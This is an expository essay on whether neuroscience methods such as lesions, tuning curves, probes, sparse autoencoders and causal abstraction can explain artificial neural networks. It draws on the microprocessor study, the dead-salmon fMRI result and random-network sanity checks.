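Human brains agreed almost perfectly by this measure, but the networks did not match them. (A corrected value can slightly exceed 1 because the reliabilities are estimates.)

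| Area | Typical agreement between people | Shortfall of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Face area | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Body area | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Place area | 1.01 | 0.31 |

The gaps were even larger when Dipani and Ratan Murty compared patterns of activity instead of average activity. In many cases, the human brain's body area matched its face area better than a network's face units did. This was despite an advantage they gave the networks, which was to use a separate set of photographs to choose the layer of each network that best matched the brain.

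The networks' face units, for example, exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. The human place area responded much less to scenes with people in them, while the networks' scene units were less affected. Because a search for differences can turn up spurious ones, Dipani and Ratan Murty developed their hypotheses using one person and one network, then tested them on other people, photographs and networks, and not all of them held up.

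The study compares units with brain regions rather than individual neurons, so a network could fail this test even if some of its units behave like particular neurons. But it is a fair test of the usual claim that a network has its own version of the face area.

Networks do contain much information about how these areas respond. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) combined network features into models that predicted the areas' responses to new images better than experts could. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that such predictions barely changed when they removed all the category-selective units, and became much worse when they used only those units. The useful information was spread across the network, mostly in units that were not category-selective.

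Predicting brain activity from a model's features requires brain data to set the weight of each feature, so some of the resemblance comes from the fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region. After training and fitting, all nine predicted it well. A good prediction therefore gave little reason to think any one design works the way the brain does.

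## Can the methods explain a known machine, and do they stay silent on an untrained one?

Comparisons between networks and brains are hard to judge partly because nobody fully understands either. Two checks avoid this problem. Researchers can apply a method to a machine that engineers already understand and see whether it leads to the right explanation. They can also apply it to an untrained network, where it should find no sign of learning.

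### Neuroscience on a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the 6502's casing in acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) were connected. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

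A good explanation of the chip already exists, and electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Lesions to another 200 stopped two games, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) If lesioning one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and lesioning another stops only Space Invaders, the pair meets the standard for a double dissociation.

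Each transistor in the chip does a small part of a general job, such as adding two digits, so none is specific to Donkey Kong. One might seem specific only because the other two games did not need a certain operation while starting up, and a fourth game might need it too. Forcing a transistor on is also different from removing it, so another kind of damage might have produced a different list.

Inferring a transistor's function from its tuning curve was just as misleading, even though the recordings were perfectly accurate. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip drew a pixel, then compared this with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak like the tuning curve of a visual neuron. They showed five examples and knew that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They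 suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Other methods gave partly correct results. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found sensible groups, including one that stores data between clock ticks and another that controls the registers' access to a shared data line. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, though a neuroscientist might have called these groups cell types. The groups also didn't explain how the chip runs a program.

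Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly detected that the instruction decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. During Donkey Kong, it detected communication between two parts of the decoder, although the two work independently.

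Finally, Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns closely followed the clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The chip could not work without these signals, but someone who knows only that a chip has a clock and uses memory knows almost nothing about how it computes.

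### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect these methods to be more meaningful on a brain than on a chip, even though the methods were made for brains. They accept that the two differ, and they advise caution about generalising from chips to brains. A brain is slower than a chip but does far more in parallel, its neurons have many more inputs than a transistor, and it evolved instead of being designed by a small team. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to explain, because it has one kind of component, it always does the same thing in the same situation, and an experimenter can record or change any part of it.

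This reply is convincing for tuning curves, because a third factor can make activity follow a stimulus in any system, but it is less convincing for lesions. Damaging any one of 44% of the chip's transistors stops every game, whereas brains and artificial networks often keep working after losing a single part. A lesion in the chip therefore tends to make a part look more specialised than it is, while an ablation in a network can easily miss what a part contributes.

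Jonas and Kording also could not control which instruction the chip was running, and they say their lesion experiments would have been more meaningful if they had been able to. But interpretability researchers can choose two prompts that differ in one word, which comes much closer to isolating a single operation than starting up Donkey Kong does.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test system that is more like a brain. They learn their tasks and spread information over many units, yet researchers can record and change everything in them. The networks only have to meet the assumptions of the method under test, not work as brains do. Some methods, such as the analysis of brain rhythms, can't be tested this way because the networks don't meet their assumptions.

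Lindsay would grade each method on each network by how far it gets:

1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. The results suggest an idea, but not one precise enough to test.
3. The results suggest a specific experiment.
4. The experiment comes out as predicted.

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in images with several kinds of noise. One method tries to split the network's activity into a part that depends on the digit and a part that depends on the noise. The method gets the lowest grade if it fails to separate them. If it succeeds, researchers can remove the noise part and test whether the network recognises digits more accurately. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result, so that failures are reported too.

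In most trained networks, nobody knows the right explanation beforehand. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may give a method credit for what they already knew. In the chip study, for example, Jonas and Kording recognised the clock among their six patterns because they could compare the patterns with a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain.

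But an explanation can make successful predictions and still be wrong. Two different algorithms for "exclusive or" passed every causal test in the same small network, so each would have earned Lindsay's top grade. Tests with a known answer still help catch such mistakes.

Researchers can test a method on a known circuit by writing a short program and translating it into the weights of a transformer. They can then count how many of the circuit's parts the method finds and how many it wrongly adds. If the circuit has five attention heads and the method returns eight, four of them correct, it has found 80% of the circuit, but half of the heads it returned are wrong. Such benchmarks are limited because a program written by a person may be much tidier than anything training produces. Lindsay warns that methods developed on clean examples may find only the simple mechanisms their designers expected.

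### Planting 3,200 features

Researchers can also plant known features in artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four popular sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the right number of dictionary entries and the right number to use at a time.

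When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

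These percentages may not apply to language models. Nobody knows whether a real model packs 32 features into each dimension, and the planted features occurred independently of one another, which real features are unlikely to do. But the experiment does show that a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong parts, even when the data really are sums of a few features. Losing rare features is also a safety concern, because a feature for an unusual kind of deception might well be rare.

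### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known test on a system that could not be doing the task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to decide what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal in 8,064 voxels while the photographs were on display with the signal during rest. The difference was statistically significant in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain.

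Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001, so a voxel containing only noise would pass about once in 1,000 tests. With 8,064 voxels, we would expect about eight to pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also tend to share noise, so false positives can form a convincing cluster.

This is the problem of multiple comparisons, and it also arises when we search through the units of a network. If we test 10,000 units that contain only noise at the common significance threshold of 0.05, about 500 will appear to respond to whatever we are looking for. If we add 100 units that do respond, and all of them pass the test, about 500 of our roughly 600 discoveries will be false.

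The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 units, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. A less strict correction limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Bennett and colleagues tried both kinds, and neither left any active voxels in the salmon.

Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the scan was meant to persuade "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to start correcting them. It did not show that brain imaging in general was unsound.

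### A random network is not a dead fish

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for similar false discoveries in AI. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences that weren't used to train it.

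The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the salmon result because the salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's activations do carry information about its input. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own vector, so the average of a sentence's vectors reveals something about which words are in it, and "terrible" is good evidence of a bad review. A probe can therefore classify the review correctly without showing anything about what BERT has learned.

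Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with random versions of itself instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the same method to each version and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, since a single tie raises *p* to 2/21, or about 0.095. A test of 12 layers that divides the threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

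Méloux and colleagues tried this with 20 random networks on three probing tasks. Every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Trained BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, and a different way of summarising each sentence might have made that advantage clearer.

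The third task was to predict a place's location from its name, using a small Pythia model. This time, Méloux and colleagues kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors already contained information about location, as we would expect from Barenholtz's results, but the trained model's final layers still did better than the random ones. Keeping the word vectors tests what the later layers added to them, whereas randomising everything tests what training contributed as a whole.

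### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Interpretability researchers had learned a similar lesson from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as randomisation erases that learning.

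Some maps did change, including the simplest kind, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. People would usually expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges, so such a map can easily seem right.

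Other methods multiply a pixel's influence by the pixel's own value, so the image itself appears in their maps. These maps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

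### Readable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders can also produce readable features from random networks. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. A language model then described what activated each feature, and they scored each description by how well it helped identify the words that activated the feature in new text.

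The trained and random versions scored similarly in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest one. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method therefore did not accept every description it was given, and the random networks did have entries that responded consistently to something in the text.

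Entries usually responded to a single word or a few words. In the trained models, but not in the random ones, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The usual score measures how well a description fits an entry, so it cannot distinguish an entry for the word "bridge" from an entry for the idea of a bridge.

A little algebra shows how readable features can survive random weights. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

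*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves *z* as the same list of mostly zeros, so a sparse autoencoder may find the same features afterward. Real networks also apply functions such as *f*. In small experiments with random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these networks can even make their input look sparser, but did not determine whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in a transformer.

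Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite control, keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing facts.

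Even within that limit, training could improve the random directions considerably. A direction at the limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so random directions don't work as well as learned ones for that task. But some scores for finding concepts hardly changed, perhaps because a dictionary with 73,728 entries is likely to contain a few that match almost any concept by chance.

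### Any algorithm in any network

Causal tests, unlike readable labels, check whether changing a network has the predicted effect. The test that both "exclusive or" algorithms passed is an example of causal abstraction. Researchers look for a map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, then patch one variable at a time. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

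*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this conclusion is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce identical activations in a layer. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. It can also produce new activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The researchers are then crediting the network with computation done by the map.

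The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models for the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". Their proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appeared. With a flexible map, itself a neural network, interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem. The researchers tested the maps on sentences they had not used for training, so testing on held-out data does not expose the problem.

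A linear map, like the one in distributed alignment search, came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. Restricting researchers to linear maps is therefore a useful safeguard, but a linear map will miss anything a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

### What an untrained network can rule out

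A result from a random network may reflect real patterns in the input, as Heap and colleagues' single-word features do, or real properties of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues note that an image network starting from random weights can learn to remove noise from a picture by training on that picture alone, which suggests that the arrangement of its layers already contributes something. An explanation that is the same for trained and random weights may therefore help people understand the architecture, but it cannot help them find out what went wrong in training.

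A trained network may use information even if a random network also preserves it. For example, a trained network may judge film reviews largely by detecting words such as "terrible", and a random network also preserves information about which words appear. Amnesic probing could test whether the trained network uses that information.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar", because a method can pass it and still give the wrong explanation. If a trained network does better than its random versions, training must have made a difference, but the network may not use what the researchers found, and their label for it may be wrong. A program that displayed a network's weights as coloured dots would also produce a different picture after training, without explaining the network.

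## Which rules of inference do neuroscientists recommend, and do they carry over?

Tests on known chips and untrained networks catch particular mistakes, but they don't explain how to get from a result to an explanation. Neuroscientists have proposed rules for that too. Many of these rules build on the work of David Marr, who studied vision and argued that understanding a complex system requires three levels of analysis:

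- **Computation:** what problem the system solves, and why.
- **Algorithm:** the steps it follows to solve the problem.
- **Implementation:** the physical parts that carry out those steps.

In the "Mary" task, for example, the computation is to name the person who receives the drink, the algorithm is to drop the repeated name, and the implementation is GPT-2 small's circuit of attention heads.

### Feathers and flight

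Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour before they look for its neural basis. Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, and they add that bats fly without feathers. Once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings, we can ask what the feathers contribute, but someone who had only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight.

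Their main complaint is that neuroscientists treat finding a cause as if it were an explanation. For example, people with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they have lost cells that produce dopamine, and medication that restores dopamine helps somewhat. The cause is well established, but it doesn't explain why having less dopamine makes people slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients can move faster but are less motivated to make the effort. Other researchers then found neurons in mice whose activity tracked the vigour of movement, and suppressing those neurons reduced it.

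Krakauer and colleagues also list verbs that make a causal result sound like an explanation. When changing a circuit changes a behaviour, researchers often write that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" the behaviour, which only restates the causal result. The list also includes "encodes", which is common in interpretability research.

Research on mirror neurons shows how an interpretation can be mistaken for a result. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Some researchers concluded that the monkey understands the other's intention, but Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of understanding. The same objection would apply to concluding from a "desperate" vector that a model is desperate.

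Krakauer and colleagues' best example of working from behaviour to mechanism is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for locating sounds from the difference between the times at which they reach each ear. Suppose a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right. If the path to a neuron from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than the path from the right ear, the two signals arrive together and the neuron fires strongly. Other neurons have different delays, so whichever neuron is most active indicates the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the circuit without the algorithm in mind.

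But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Researchers learned from behaviour what problem to look for, but they had to study the animals' brains to learn which algorithm each species uses.

This also limits what Krakauer and colleagues can conclude from Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor. They point out that nobody was playing the games during the ten seconds of activity analysed, and they recommend starting with what the chip has to do for a player. That would be a better experiment, but very different chips can run Donkey Kong, so even a perfect analysis of the game would not reveal how this chip fetches and carries out instructions.

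### Finding a cause is not finding a mechanism

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that many interpretability studies find a component with a causal effect and present it as a mechanism without specifying what the component does. They suggest this may be why causal tracing failed to show where to edit facts: researchers had found layers that carry the facts, but may have been wrong about what those layers do with them.

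They recommend describing a model at four levels. Three are Marr's, and between the algorithm and the implementation they add "primitives", the basic operations that the algorithm uses. For recalling facts, the levels might be:

1. **Computation.** Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", return the attribute that completes the fact, "Paris".
2. **Algorithm.** Raise the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together. Add the scores and choose the highest.
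3. **Primitives.** Use pairs of "keys" and "values". A key detects a pattern in the input, and its value supplies information associated with that pattern.
4. **Implementation.** Ordinary layers or attention layers store the pairs.

An algorithm leads to predictions that a location alone does not. Suppose a model has these scores for the capital of Australia:

| | From "Australia" | From "capital" | From both together | Total |
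|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sydney | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If we remove the part that responds to both together, Canberra's total falls to 4 and the model should answer "Sydney". Removing it should matter less for France, whose capital is also its best-known city. We could not predict this difference if we knew only that the part was important for recalling facts.

Vilas and colleagues also recommend "severe" tests, which are likely to expose a proposed mechanism if it is wrong. The flexible maps would not provide a severe test, because they matched an algorithm even to random networks that could not do the task. A proposed mechanism should also make different predictions from its rivals and hold for the inputs and models it is meant to cover. For example, an account of how models recall facts should work for literature as well as geography, and for prompts that real users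 write.

They recommend working on all the levels together, so that findings at one level limit what is plausible at the others, and unlike Krakauer and colleagues, they do not insist on starting with behaviour. They also criticise the opposite plan of studying a network's smallest parts without a prior theory, which Olah has supported. Researchers still have to choose which parts to study, which inputs to use and what counts as an interesting response, and these choices involve assumptions, stated or not.

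### Following a French unit

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for deciding how much a result shows, plus a "principle 0" about measurement that applies to all of them. The principles would apply, for example, if a researcher found a unit in a language model that was much more active on French text than on English text.

Principle 0 is that every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement. If the French text came from Wikipedia and the English text from novels, a unit that responds more to the French text may be responding to encyclopedic writing. It may also be responding to accented letters, in which case it should be active for Portuguese and less active for French with the accents removed. If the unit still responds more to French after the researcher controls for source and accents, the researcher can claim that it responds more to French than to the other kinds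 of text tested.

The first numbered principle is to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. The researcher found a single unit, but the model may represent French along a direction that involves many units. One test is to train a probe on all the other units in the layer. If it identifies French just as well, the information is also available elsewhere, and the researcher can claim only that this unit is one place to find it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring levels, but do not expect researchers to check every possible one.

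Next, the researcher has to test whether the model uses the information. While the model processes French text, the researcher can replace the unit's activation with its average value on English text. If the model becomes worse at predicting the next French word, and similar changes to other units do less harm, the researcher can claim that the model uses the unit to predict French. If nothing changes, the model may not use the unit, or other units may compensate for the change.

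The third principle separates causal relevance from causal role. The unit might help set the language of the model's output, or it might represent France as a topic. To test this, the researcher can give the model "The capital of England is" and raise the unit's activation to a level it normally reaches on French text. If the unit sets the language, the answer should change from "London" to "Londres". If it represents France, the model might say "Paris". If raising the activation changes the language but not the meaning across many such prompts, the researcher can claim that the unit helps set the output language. If the answers change in neither way, the unit may have some other role, such as recording the language of the input.

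The fourth principle is that researchers can claim to know how the parts work together only after testing how they depend on one another. For example, earlier units might detect common French words and activate the French unit, which then causes later units to favour French words. If so, silencing the earlier units should quiet both the French unit and the later ones, while silencing the French unit should affect only the later ones. If the later units stay active when the French unit is silent, they must have another source of information.

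Finally, the researcher should find out what stays the same across conditions. Other models might have no single French unit but all have a French direction with the same place in the sequence. The original claim would still hold for the first model, but the more general finding would be about the sequence. The researcher would then return to the first principle and study the direction instead of the unit. Hu and colleagues call their framework "recursive" for this reason, and say that a single study can address a few of the principles in any order.

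The sequence shows how little the original observation establishes. The measurements alone can support "this unit responds to French", but "this unit makes the model write in French" also requires testing whether the model uses the unit and what role the unit plays. Hu and colleagues support their principles with examples from past research, but do not test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. Programmed transformers would be good for this test because their circuits are already known.

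### Have these tools worked for neuroscience?

*Trading places*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, is more pessimistic. Rakaar (2026) identifies its author as Gershman in a page of reading notes, *causality, prediction in neuro, ai*. Samuel Gershman is a Harvard professor who studies learning, memory and decision-making, according to The Transmitter's profile *Samuel Gershman*.

Gershman argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been exchanging goals. Neuroscientists used to look for causes, but now increasingly build models to predict brain activity and rank them on leaderboards such as Brain-Score. Machine-learning researchers, who used to care mainly about prediction, now look for circuits.

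The difference matters because a good prediction can rely on something that isn't a cause. Gershman's example is L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use a patient's headaches to predict that the symptoms will improve. But if the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away and the improvement remains, so headaches no longer predict it. The link between dopamine and the symptoms should still hold. Gershman therefore describes a causal explanation as one whose predictions remain true under intervention. Researchers have to measure and change the parts of the system to find out which predictions do.

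Gershman doubts that neuroscience's tools are good enough for this. Gershman's essay cites proofs that finding circuits can take impossibly long, edits that work even when made in the wrong place, and summaries of a model's activity that fail on new kinds of data. Gershman thinks that these results should worry neuroscientists as well as AI researchers, and that neuroscientists keep using the tools largely because they have nothing better.

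Gershman calls the barriers to finding circuits "insurmountable", which is too strong because the proofs concern the worst case. Researchers found most of the other failures by running a further test, such as editing a different layer or trying new data. These failures are good evidence against trusting a single experiment, but weaker evidence that well-controlled experiments don't work. Gershman ends more hopefully, writing that the exchange has been valuable "if only for revealing the limitations of our tools".

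For the essay, Gershman asked eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation in their field, and whether mapping circuits can adequately explain deep learning or the brain. There is no consensus on the first question. In November, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. Prediction and explanation can at least support each other, as when Ding and colleagues' predictive network helped them find two-part receptive fields in mice.

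### The case for looking inside

The simplest reply to Gershman is that neuroscientists' tools may work better on networks than on brains, because researchers have full access to a network. Olah argued this in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience, and asked the audience to help study language models. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by an attendee, part of the argument was that if we can't understand language models, which are easier to study, we probably can't understand the brain either.

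According to this attendee, the talk was not well received, and the audience applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee agreed that models are easier to study but thought Olah had misjudged the audience, because many researchers who mainly wanted to understand intelligent systems had already moved to AI, while those who stayed in neuroscience wanted to understand animals. This is one person's impression, and it is more about what neuroscientists want to study than about whether their methods work on models.

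Philosophers of science have also defended the search for mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree with the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook that mechanistic interpretability is looking for mechanisms in the same sense that biologists are. A mechanism in this sense is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Explaining a phenomenon by its mechanism is useful because it shows how one might change or control the phenomenon.

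Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct set of parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other. They make the same point in reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best choice may depend on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

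This is a better standard than asking whether features are "real", because researchers can test whether features meet it. It is also stricter than readability, since a dictionary of clearly labeled features would still fail if the features did not help anyone predict or change what the model does.

Williams and colleagues also think it is a mistake to contrast mechanisms with behaviour, because unusual errors can show which algorithm a system uses, and researchers can confirm what an internal part does only by observing its effects on behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues agree that behaviour is important, although they criticise how neuroscientists study mechanisms, while Williams and colleagues defend studying them.

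### Which rules carry over

Rules about what a type of evidence can show apply unchanged to artificial neural networks. In any system, a probe may read information that the system doesn't use, and a part can be necessary for a behaviour without doing what its label suggests. Perfect recordings do not fix either problem. Researchers also need to describe a behaviour precisely before explaining it, and to run tests that their explanation could fail.

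Other rules exist because brains are hard to measure. Neuroscientists have to correct for noisy scans, account for voxels that combine many neurons, and consider how a brain has reorganised since a stroke. Someone studying a model with fixed weights has none of these problems.

Krakauer and colleagues' rule that researchers should study behaviour first carries over to AI models in a weaker form. Animal experiments are slow, so recording from the brain without knowing what to look for wastes time. A researcher can search a model's units in minutes and study its behaviour afterwards. But a quick search through thousands of units will also produce many false discoveries, so the researcher still needs a precise hypothesis and new data to test it on.

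The rule about natural behaviour needs more adjustment. Krakauer and colleagues want neuroscientists to study what an animal does to survive in its habitat, because evolution shaped its brain for that. A language model has no habitat. The nearest equivalents are its training text and the requests people send it, which can be very different from each other. A circuit that researchers find using sentences from a few templates may not be the one that matters when someone asks for help with a tax return.

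Arguments from evolution carry over least well. Some theorists have suggested adding levels to Marr's framework to cover how a system learns and how evolution produced that ability, but Vilas and colleagues warn that what we know about these processes in animals does not easily extend to AI. Marc Coutanche argued in The Transmitter in November 2026 that scientists should not call artificial networks "model organisms", partly because doing so disregards how much a shared evolutionary history can explain. When neuroscientists find a circuit in mice, common ancestry gives them some reason to look for it in people, but they would need separate evidence to expect it in a language model.
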